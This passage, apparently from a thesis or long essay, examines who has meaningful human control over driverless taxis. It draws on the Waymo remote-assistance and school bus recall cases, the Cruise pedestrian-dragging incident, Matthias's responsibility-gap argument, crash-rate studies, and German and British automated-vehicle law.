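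The DMV could take the taxis off one type of road without knowing how to correct their software. Waymo knows how to correct it, but in California the company no longer decides alone when the correction is good enough. Neither the DMV nor Waymo had stopped the problem from recurring after the first pause.

### Remote assistance

Remote assistants come closest to driving the taxis. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use them. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's assistants can offer information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

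Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar arrangement. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, one of whom usually answers within seconds. The assistant may check whether the taxi is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The taxi keeps driving itself while it waits, and the software resolves most requests before an answer arrives. The software can also reject the advice. Waymo gives the example of a taxi that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

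Nobody watches the taxis continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. The company was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour that an assistant was on duty. The fleet has since grown, and if the number of assistants has not, there are now about 64 vehicles for each assistant. Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential.

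*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote assistants step in. The frequency matters for judging who has control, because an assistant who answers one question a month for each taxi has much less influence than one who answers ten on every trip. The companies have a commercial motive for secrecy, since competitors could use the figures to judge how good the software is. Markey's office wants to argue for federal rules, but the refusals are a matter of record.

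Companies also differ in how much an assistant can do. At May Mobility, assistants may approve manoeuvres that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If such a company ran the taxi behind the cyclist, a person might decide whether it should cross the solid line. Tesla's remote staff can take operational control by driving a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

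An assistant at Waymo is poorly placed to exercise moral control over how the taxis behave in general, because the assistant sees one vehicle for a few seconds, answers one question and then becomes available to help another. During those few seconds, though, the answer can determine what the taxi does.

### The pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

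Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, it was supposed to move the taxi out of traffic. There is a good reason for this rule, because a damaged car in a traffic lane endangers everyone who comes up behind it. The taxi responded to that reason but not to the woman's overwhelming reason for it to stay where it was.

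Cruise's engineers had programmed the taxi to pull over after some collisions, but apparently they had not foreseen that it might do so with a person underneath. An ordinary driver who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would probably have got out to look, but the software had no equivalent response to not knowing where she was.

Cruise was able to change the software afterwards, and did so through a recall of 950 vehicles in November. By then the California DMV had suspended Cruise's permits, and the company had stopped its driverless service nationwide.

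The DMV's decision came three weeks after the crash, partly because Cruise had been slow to make the dragging clear. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise's staff tried to show a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection. They relied on the video to inform the regulators, and nobody told them that the taxi had dragged the woman. A public authority can contribute to moral control of a machine only if it finds out what the machine did, and the DMV depended on Cruise, the company it was supposed to oversee, for that information.

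### The power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo taxis stopped at junctions, some long enough to hold up other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

The taxis were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo said a few days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many taxis sent requests at once during the power cut that a backlog built up.

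If 700 taxis send a request in the same minute and each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants who do nothing else need more than three minutes to clear the queue. By then, some of the taxis will have reached another dark junction. A ratio of taxis to assistants that is adequate on an ordinary day, when requests come at different times, may be far too high when one event affects a whole city.

Here the taxis failed to respond to the reasons of everyone stuck behind them, who might have included an ambulance crew. Stopping is fairly safe for a taxi's own passenger, but it is much less satisfactory for a city when hundreds of taxis stop on the same evening.

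People at Waymo must have known about the confirmation requests, because they had chosen them. The company described them as a precaution from its early days, when the fleet was smaller. Each part of the arrangement was sensible, and the weakness appeared only when someone considered the size of the fleet, the number of assistants and a citywide emergency together. Waymo was able to correct it by changing the software to give the taxis information about power cuts and let them proceed more decisively. City officials and stranded drivers knew best which streets needed clearing, but they could not make that change.

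### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of why this happened.

The taxis had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. It had caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

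The taxi was therefore responding to a genuine reason, the bus driver's interest in a clear road, when the children's safety mattered far more. The proximity scale would not have prevented this mistake, because letting buses pass and stopping for children are both norms, and neither is obviously more distal than the other.

The recall report and later official documents give an unusually clear record of who acted, and when.

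| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new predictions |
| 22 September 2025 | A taxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then goes on before the stop arm is in, the first known case |
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent fix |
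| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in all the affected taxis |
| 2 December 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A taxi passes a school bus in Austin after a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Nobody at Waymo seems to have understood the weakness when the company released the software. Once engineers found it, the Field Safety Committee had the authority to send out a correction before the next regular release. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles, so it did not need anyone else's permission to update them. Even so, 56 days passed between the first known case and the last update. Waymo has linked 12 police citations to the fault, which caused no collisions. The taxis already had the fix by the time of the recall, which put the fault and its cause on the public record.

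The Austin school district was in the opposite position to the committee. It knew when and where children were getting on and off its buses, and it had documented 19 violations by Waymo's taxis. According to the district's letter in Government Technology, one taxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether it had. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo would not suspend its service because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

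NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. While human drivers went past, the taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by humans.

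The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice. When a taxi requests help because its software cannot resolve a question, the software can hardly reject a wrong answer. The safeguard may work well when a suggested path has a cyclist in it, since the sensors can detect the cyclist, but poorly when the advice misidentifies what the sensors are detecting.

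The assistant is answerable for a wrong answer. But other people decided that one person's answer should be enough to send a taxi past a school bus, and how many seconds that person would normally take to give it. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires further training. This is a reasonable way to maintain standards. If it were the only consequence, the assistant would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions too.

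In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true, and eight months without a citation is some evidence that the later changes worked, although police can cite only violations that somebody notices.

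### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The same problem arises in companies. Sometimes someone is responsible, but outsiders cannot find out who. In harder cases, nobody knew enough or had enough influence to deserve much blame.

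The school bus fault may be one of the harder cases. The engineers who made the taxis keep clear of buses did useful work, and so did those who improved the predictions. If these were different people, each group could truthfully say its own work was sound. Whoever approved the release may have seen only good test results.

As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it, the tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow a group to have this understanding, and they say that a company, a society or a state can have meaningful human control of a system. If they are right, Waymo could have meaningful human control of its taxis even if no individual at Waymo did.

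Christian List and Philip Pettit make a respectable argument in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can make decisions of their own. They use cases in which a group's judgement differs from that of most of its members. Suppose a committee of three will release new software only if the taxis stop reliably for buses and the remote assistants can answer requests in time.

| Member | Do the taxis stop reliably? | Can the assistants answer in time? | Should the company release the software? |
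|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each of the two conditions and follows the result, it will release the software, because each condition has a majority. Yet two of the three members think the company should not release it. The decision comes from the committee's procedure and not simply from what most members think.

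This supports the idea that a company can decide things in its own right, but it is hardly reassuring, because the committee has released software that most of its members consider unsafe, and each of them can say so afterwards. Ben and Carla each voted honestly. All three members can still answer for the procedure, since they could have insisted on a final vote on the release itself or given any member the power to stop it. When a company makes a decision that none of its members would defend, the people who set up or accepted the procedure are the best candidates to answer for the result.

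A company can therefore be in control even though no single employee understands everything about its taxis. An engineer can know about the predictions, a manager about the assistants and a lawyer about school buses, as long as someone has the job of combining this knowledge and the authority to act on it. Waymo's Field Safety Committee did this job in October 2025, although slowly. At Cruise, a hundred people knew about the dragging, but nobody made sure that the regulators knew. The company had the knowledge and people with authority, but nobody had a clear duty to connect the two.

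Waymo's recall report identifies the committee and board that made the decisions, but not their members. That is not enough for outsiders to hold those people accountable. The parents of a student in Austin could complain to the company, but they could not ask any particular person why the taxis kept running at school times. Companies have some good reasons to withhold names, including the risk of threats against employees. However, a company could protect most of its staff and still name one senior person who must explain these decisions in public.

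Even a well-organised company can correct only the faults it knows about. The committee could not correct this one until Waymo's engineers discovered why the taxis were driving on, and by then the company had already sent the software to thousands of vehicles.

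## Can people control what they cannot foresee?

The school bus fault surprised the company that released the software. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such surprises are unavoidable with machines that learn, and that it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do. If he is right, driverless taxis may fail the tracing condition, because nobody understands them well enough to answer for what they do.

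### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with how responsibility for a machine is usually divided. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Candles need no manual, because everybody knows what they do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

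Learning machines undermine this division, because nobody can predict everything they will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then collides with a small child.

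The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular case, so nobody has enough control over it.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

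Society must therefore give up either learning machines or human responsibility for what they do. Matthias thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do jobs such as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

He supports premise 2 with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct all of it. Someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves, because what it has learned is spread over many numbers that nobody can read directly. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and may continue learning during use. If it does, mistakes are part of how it works, and earlier tests go out of date.

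The last point applies less to driverless taxis than to the lift. The school bus fault came from new software that Waymo released, not from anything the taxis had learned on the road. If a taxi's software stays the same between releases, engineers can test each version before releasing it. But they can't test every street scene, or work out from the numbers in a network how it will respond to a new one. Premise 2 is therefore partly true of taxis. It is less clear that people lack control of a machine because they can't predict what it will do in a particular case.

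### Four responsibility gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be lost, whereas Matthias writes as if there were only one. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to a driverless taxi.

| Gap | What is missing | How a taxi could open it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | It causes an avoidable collision that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
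| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Engineers cannot tell an injured cyclist, or one another, why it swerved |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A regulator permits taxis that it cannot assess for itself |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager thinks that the risks to cyclists are somebody else's job |

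Matthias's argument concerns culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a culpability gap can occur, but they point out that the problem of many hands produced such gaps long before machines could learn. They worry that victims will be less likely to receive compensation and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

The other three gaps depend much less on foresight. People can often explain a failure they did not predict, as Waymo's engineers did when they found out why the taxis were passing school buses. That explanation narrowed the gap in moral accountability, although it came too late to prevent the first violations. Even if a machine is perfectly predictable, a regulator can be unable to account for its own decisions because the company withholds the information it needs. A gap in active responsibility can result from poor training or pressure that employees can't resist.

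A driverless taxi can therefore create all four gaps, but its unpredictability is the main cause of only one. Making the software easier to explain would not close them all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that an explanation may be available only after the event, and only to a few experts. They also think explainable software is not always necessary, because people who know a system is opaque can still answer for their decision to use it.

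### Controlling a policy

A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but by setting the odds it controls how much it wins in a year. The people behind a driverless taxi might similarly control a policy and the resulting rate of harm without foreseeing each collision.

Suppose an engineer sets the braking threshold for a fleet of automated taxis that makes 10 million trips a year. The software estimates the chance that a taxi is about to hit something, and brakes hard if that chance reaches the threshold. A lower threshold prevents more collisions but causes more needless stops, and one needless stop in 2,000 leads to another vehicle hitting the taxi from behind. These numbers are invented.

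| Threshold | Needless stops a year | Collisions with someone ahead | Collisions from behind | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 1% | 120,000 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The engineer can reject the first and last settings because they cause more collisions than the other two. Thresholds of 20% and 5% lead to the same total, but the lower one means eight fewer collisions with people ahead and eight more from behind. She makes a moral decision that she can explain to either group: she chooses 5% because pedestrians and cyclists have no car body to protect them.

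At this setting, about one trip in 450,000 ends in a collision, and the engineer can't predict which. If the collisions are independent, about 19 years in 20 will have between 13 and 31 of them, and the chance of a year with none is less than one in a billion. A careful driver can reasonably expect to hurt nobody in a given year, but the engineer is practically certain that there will be collisions. She therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse, and can only try to justify her choice by showing that the other settings were worse.

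Matthias rejects a statistical reply in a footnote. He says that knowing 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it doesn't help with the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure doesn't identify anyone to blame for the stranded executive. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as the drunk driver is when she doesn't know whether she will hit anyone.

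One of Matthias's own examples also supports the statistical reply. A program learns to detect lung cancer so that it can be used in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which makes false alarms more common. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits are known, because the programmer has done the best he could. But that reason defends the programmer's choice, and he could make that choice only because he controlled the balance between the two kinds of error. If he had chosen the opposite balance and the program had sent many patients home with undetected cancer, they could blame him even though he had not foreseen any individual case.

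The reply depends on the engineer's numbers being right. If electric scooters become popular and the software handles them badly, the 5% setting might lead to 40 collisions a year instead of 22, and she would not know until she measured again. The table also omits failures that nobody has thought of, such as a taxi pulling over with a pedestrian underneath, so she controls only the rates of the harms she has thought to measure.

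Controlling the policy also does not give her control of a particular collision. If an injured cyclist asks why the taxi did not brake, she can explain why the threshold is 5%, and an investigation may show that the software had put the chance of a collision at 4%. That would explain why the taxi did not brake, but it would not mean that she decided to hit the cyclist or could have prevented that particular collision.

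### What crash rates show

Researchers can now compare the crash rates of real driverless taxis with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo itself, covers 56.7 million miles that its taxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state figures for the distance people drive. According to Waymo, the study divides crashes into 11 types and counts them regardless of fault.

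Compared with human drivers, Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The figure for serious injuries is uncertain because such crashes are rare. On its safety page, Waymo gives a human rate of 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over the distance in the study, and an 85% reduction leaves about two. If we treat the human rate as exact, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 40% to about 98%.

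Waymo later claimed 94% fewer of these crashes over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, EVwire reported. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 48, and the same rough calculation gives a reduction between 82% and 99%.

Streetsblog (2026) reported on a study from outside the company, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The difference may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reportable to the police.

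These results are good evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers where they operate. However, Waymo chooses those places, and its record combines successive versions of the software. The studies also count only crashes, so they leave out the school bus fault, which put children at risk.

A low crash rate is evidence of safety, but it does not show that anyone has control. The orphaned taxi, which nobody can correct or withdraw, could have the same record as the maintained one. To show that it controls its taxis' crash rate, a company could, for example, predict that a software change would prevent a third of collisions with cyclists, make the change, and check the result. Comparing taxis with human drivers doesn't test for that control. A high crash rate can also be under control, as when the managers chose close passing to save time.

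### When the risk is tolerable

If the taxis are safe enough, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody is to blame for the remaining collisions. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend a similar view about autonomous weapons, using examples from civilian engineering.

Every engineered system has what the paper calls a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its benefits, and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses in conditions it ought to withstand, the engineer, the inspector or a user is responsible. If it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, possibly nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

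With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the required standard. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug meets this standard until we know how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated. Similarly, one collision doesn't show that 5% was the wrong braking threshold. Simpson and Müller add that the drug's maker is responsible for the harm and may owe the patient compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug and deserves no blame.

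Simpson and Müller set two conditions for imposing a new risk on people who have not agreed to it. The new risk must be lower for those people than the one it replaces, and as low as is technologically feasible. Reducing total deaths is not enough. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others.

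By this standard, a taxi company should show that its taxis make each group of road users safer. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists are encouraging, but figures for such broad groups could hide a higher risk to a smaller group, such as wheelchair users.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable, but they have three objections to Simpson and Müller's view. First, the view comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers largely know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Second, a standard of technological feasibility may let engineers decide what is reasonable, and the public may disagree with them. For a similar reason, courts have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions in negligence cases. Third, even if nobody is to blame for an accident, people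 may still owe the victim an explanation and have a duty to make the technology safer.

The second objection is partly unfair, because Simpson and Müller treat the tolerance level as a moral standard and give public authorities the duty to set it. But "technologically feasible" is a poor guide for taxis. A taxi that never exceeded walking pace would be feasible and probably safer, so somebody has to decide how much safety to give up for speed, and that is not purely an engineering decision.

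The third objection is right, and it also affects what the deflationary view can say about control. Simpson and Müller can excuse an engineer for a collision because somebody set a standard, tested the taxis against it and found they met it. If nobody did these things, the company can't say it accepted a tolerable risk, because it didn't know what the risk was. So their defence presupposes that people control the policy.

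### When a failure becomes known

Once a company learns that a failure can happen, it can no longer say that it did not foresee it. Matthias observes that when a machine operates out of its maker's sight, the maker may not discover a fault until much later. A company with a fleet of taxis can discover faults sooner because it can collect records from every vehicle, and it can then send corrections to all of them.

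Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the engineer's taxis misjudge people pushing wheelie bins and hit one person a week across the fleet. She didn't foresee this, and when she discovers it, she learns that a correction will take eight weeks. She can stop the fleet, keep the taxis off streets on bin collection days, or carry on and expect eight more collisions. She now has to answer for whichever she chooses. Anyone hit during those eight weeks can ask why the taxis were still there, which the first victim could not ask because she didn't yet know about the problem.

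Ignorance doesn't excuse a company that chooses not to read its taxis' records. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road if she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They find this more controversial for developers, who have less power over that decision.

Matthias comes close to conceding this. He says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. People can drive taxis, so there is an alternative to driverless ones. Releasing a driverless taxi is therefore a real choice, and a company that does so should expect some faults that nobody has found yet.

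Updates can also introduce faults, as the school bus case shows. Each new version makes the fleet's past crash rate a less reliable guide to future crashes, so a company that changes its software every month never has a long record for the version on the road. The problem would be worse if each taxi learned independently, like Matthias's lift, because each could then develop different faults. A company can avoid this by training the software centrally and testing it before each release, although its taxis will then adapt more slowly. Matthias thought useful machines would have to learn while in operation, but Waymo's releases suggest that a company can make many of the improvements itself.

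None of this helps the first person hit while pushing a wheelie bin. The company must answer for releasing software that might have undiscovered faults, and for how quickly it could find them. If it tested the taxis carefully and monitored them well, nobody may be to blame for that first collision, which would be a real culpability gap. The company would still owe the victim an explanation and have to decide whether to keep the taxis on the road.

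## Does legal responsibility show that someone is in control?

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't write a ticket, because state law let them cite only a licensed person and the taxi had no driver. *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* (Jacobs) reports that the state has since changed its rules so that officers can cite the company.

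Making someone legally responsible for a machine doesn't give that person control of it. When a machine does harm, legislators can assign at least three kinds of responsibility. Compensation is money for whoever was hurt. A duty to act is an obligation to do something about the machine, such as stopping it or correcting its software. Blame is condemnation of a wrongdoer, which courts express mainly through criminal convictions.

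A motorist who carelessly knocks down a cyclist may bear the duty to act, the blame and the liability to pay compensation. Even then, a court can divide the fault, as a Florida jury did in the Benavides case in 2025, when it held both Tesla and a driver responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. When nobody drives, legislators have to decide who bears each responsibility. A duty to act is pointless unless the person can carry it out, and blame is unfair unless they had some control, but a person can be liable for compensation without having had control or the ability to act.

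### Treaties written for drivers

The Geneva convention of 1949 and the Vienna convention of 1968 require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Both treaties also count someone who guides animals along a road as a driver, so the drafters weren't thinking only of people who steer vehicles. A drover controls cattle that walk by themselves, but walks with them and can turn them aside.

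Governments have loosened the Vienna convention twice. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed systems that meet UN vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off. According to the Bundestag's research service, level 3 driving was not permitted in Germany, or was at least legally doubtful, before the legal changes of 2016 and 2017, because it lets the driver attend to other things.

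Under Article 34 bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022 according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), a vehicle now counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on operating such vehicles. This rule applies only within that country. Tractatenblad's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis". The treaty therefore recognises that software can have operational control, but leaves each country to decide who is legally responsible.

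UN vehicle regulations mostly concern how manufacturers build vehicles. Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorways, at first only below 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h. According to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*, the vehicle must check that the driver is in the seat, belted in and available to take over, and a "black box" must store data that investigators can retrieve after a crash. The recorder can help show whether the system or the driver had operational control, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to take over. UN regulators have since developed wider rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to document why their systems are safe and monitor how they perform in use.

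### Germany's technical supervisor

If an automated vehicle requires someone to be ready to take over, that person is still the driver under German law. Section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, applies this to anyone who switches on the automation and uses it as intended, even if they are not steering by hand. A 2021 law requires no driver for level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas. It divides duties among the manufacturer, the keeper (whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense) and a technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company.

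The supervisor can deactivate the taxi at any time and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the taxi's lane beside the solid line. The taxi can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it must stop safely, propose a way past and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. Even if the supervisor approves crossing the line, the taxi still must not cross if doing so would endanger someone. But the taxi can lawfully continue behind the slow cyclist at 12 kilometres an hour, so the supervisor may never hear about that situation.

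Either the vehicle or the supervisor can trigger the safe stop. In the final wording put to the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house of parliament, the vehicle stops in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact any passengers. Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the job doesn't require constant watching, which people do badly.

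An ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, sets requirements for all three parties. As issued in 2022, it required the supervisor to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer and a qualification as an engineer or technician. An ordinary driver needs far less technical knowledge. A supervisor who negligently approves a dangerous manoeuvre can be liable for the harm, and the keeper must insure against that liability. The Bundestag's research service lists the supervisor as a new party who can be liable.

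The supervisor comes close to satisfying the tracing condition for the manoeuvre around the van. An identifiable person with relevant training looked at the situation, knew the decision was theirs and made it. But if the taxi misjudges a cyclist without detecting any problem, it sends no signal, and the supervisor has no reason to intervene. The supervisor also can't rewrite the software that caused the mistake.

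The keeper has broader duties, including maintaining the automated systems and making sure somebody does the supervisor's job. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person who wants a vehicle for their own use could hardly fulfil these duties. In practice, the keeper will usually be a company with staff and workshops.

Some of these duties are meant to make the keeper find out what condition the vehicle is in. The keeper must fully inspect the vehicle every 90 days and test-drive it as part of the checks before operation. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the fixed 90-day interval is disproportionate and the test drive not strictly necessary, because modern vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. Bitkom has a point about the test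 drive, which would be unlikely to reveal a fault like Waymo's school bus fault. But self-diagnosis canvmiss such faults too, since a system that misjudges cyclists may not detect anything wrong.

The manufacturer knows most about the software. It must assess the risk of electronic attacks, write the operating manual and offer training to the people who run the vehicle. The law gives roles to several people who each know or can do something useful, but it doesn't require any one of them to understand the software, accept responsibility for its general behaviour and also have the power to change it.

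### Britain's self-driving entity

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control of a vehicle as control of its motion, which is close to operational control. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment has this control and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The Act gives responsibility to people and companies who are not in control by this definition.

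| Role | Powers and duties | Required competence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Ensure that the vehicle goes on driving safely and legally | Good repute, sound finances, ability to do the job | Orders to correct, compensate or pay a penalty; prosecution over safety information |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user-in-charge | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | The same | The same, for breaches of its own requirements |
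| User-in-charge, a person at the controls who is not driving | Take over when the vehicle demands it | Fitness and qualification to drive | None for how the vehicle drives itself, with exceptions |
| Nominated individual | Answer for information that a company gives the government | None in the Act, only consent | Prosecution alongside the company |

The user-in-charge is treated much more fairly than the Uber operator in Arizona was. When the vehicle signals that they must take over, it must give them enough time to prepare and do so, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if they fail. They lose their immunity when that time runs out, except for an offence that results from the vehicle's failure to cope as required. How fair this is will depend on how much time regulators consider enough.

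For a driverless taxi, the self-driving entity matters most. It has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass a test of safe and legal driving, so a company that designed an excellent taxi and then abandoned it would fail in this duty. The abandoned taxi could not lawfully operate under the Act, which requires a self-driving entity of good financial standing at all times. If there were none, the government could withdraw the authorisation. Anyone who then knowingly used the taxi without a driver would commit an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the taxi killed someone.

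When an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule, officials ask whether an individual in control who did the same thing would have committed an offence, assuming nothing can be proved about that individual's state of mind. If so, the vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction". Even if nobody acted wrongly, the government may then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, put right the harm or pay a penalty. It may also suspend the vehicle's authorisation.

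The Act punishes companies most severely for false or missing safety information. The maximum is five years in prison, or 14 if someone is killed or seriously injured in the kind of dangerous incident that the information would have warned of. If the Act had applied when Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian, the company's failure to make the dragging clear to regulators could have been a crime even if the software fault was not. The government can also require a company to produce a particular employee for questioning, including one abroad, which would help outsiders find out who knew what in a large company.

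Regulations may require each company to nominate an individual to be responsible for its information. If the company commits an information offence, so does this person, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. They therefore have a strong reason to learn what the vehicles can and can't do, and know that they will have to answer for the information. This comes close to what tracing requires. But they don't have to answer for the driving, and the Act doesn't give them authority to take even one taxi off the road.

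The role could become a moral crumple zone. A court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when deciding whether the individual is guilty, so the individual could be convicted even if the company is not. Requiring the nominee's consent gives some protection, but an ambitious junior manager might accept a nomination that a director would refuse. Regulations could prevent this by requiring the nominee to be senior enough to stop the service.

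### The position in late 2026

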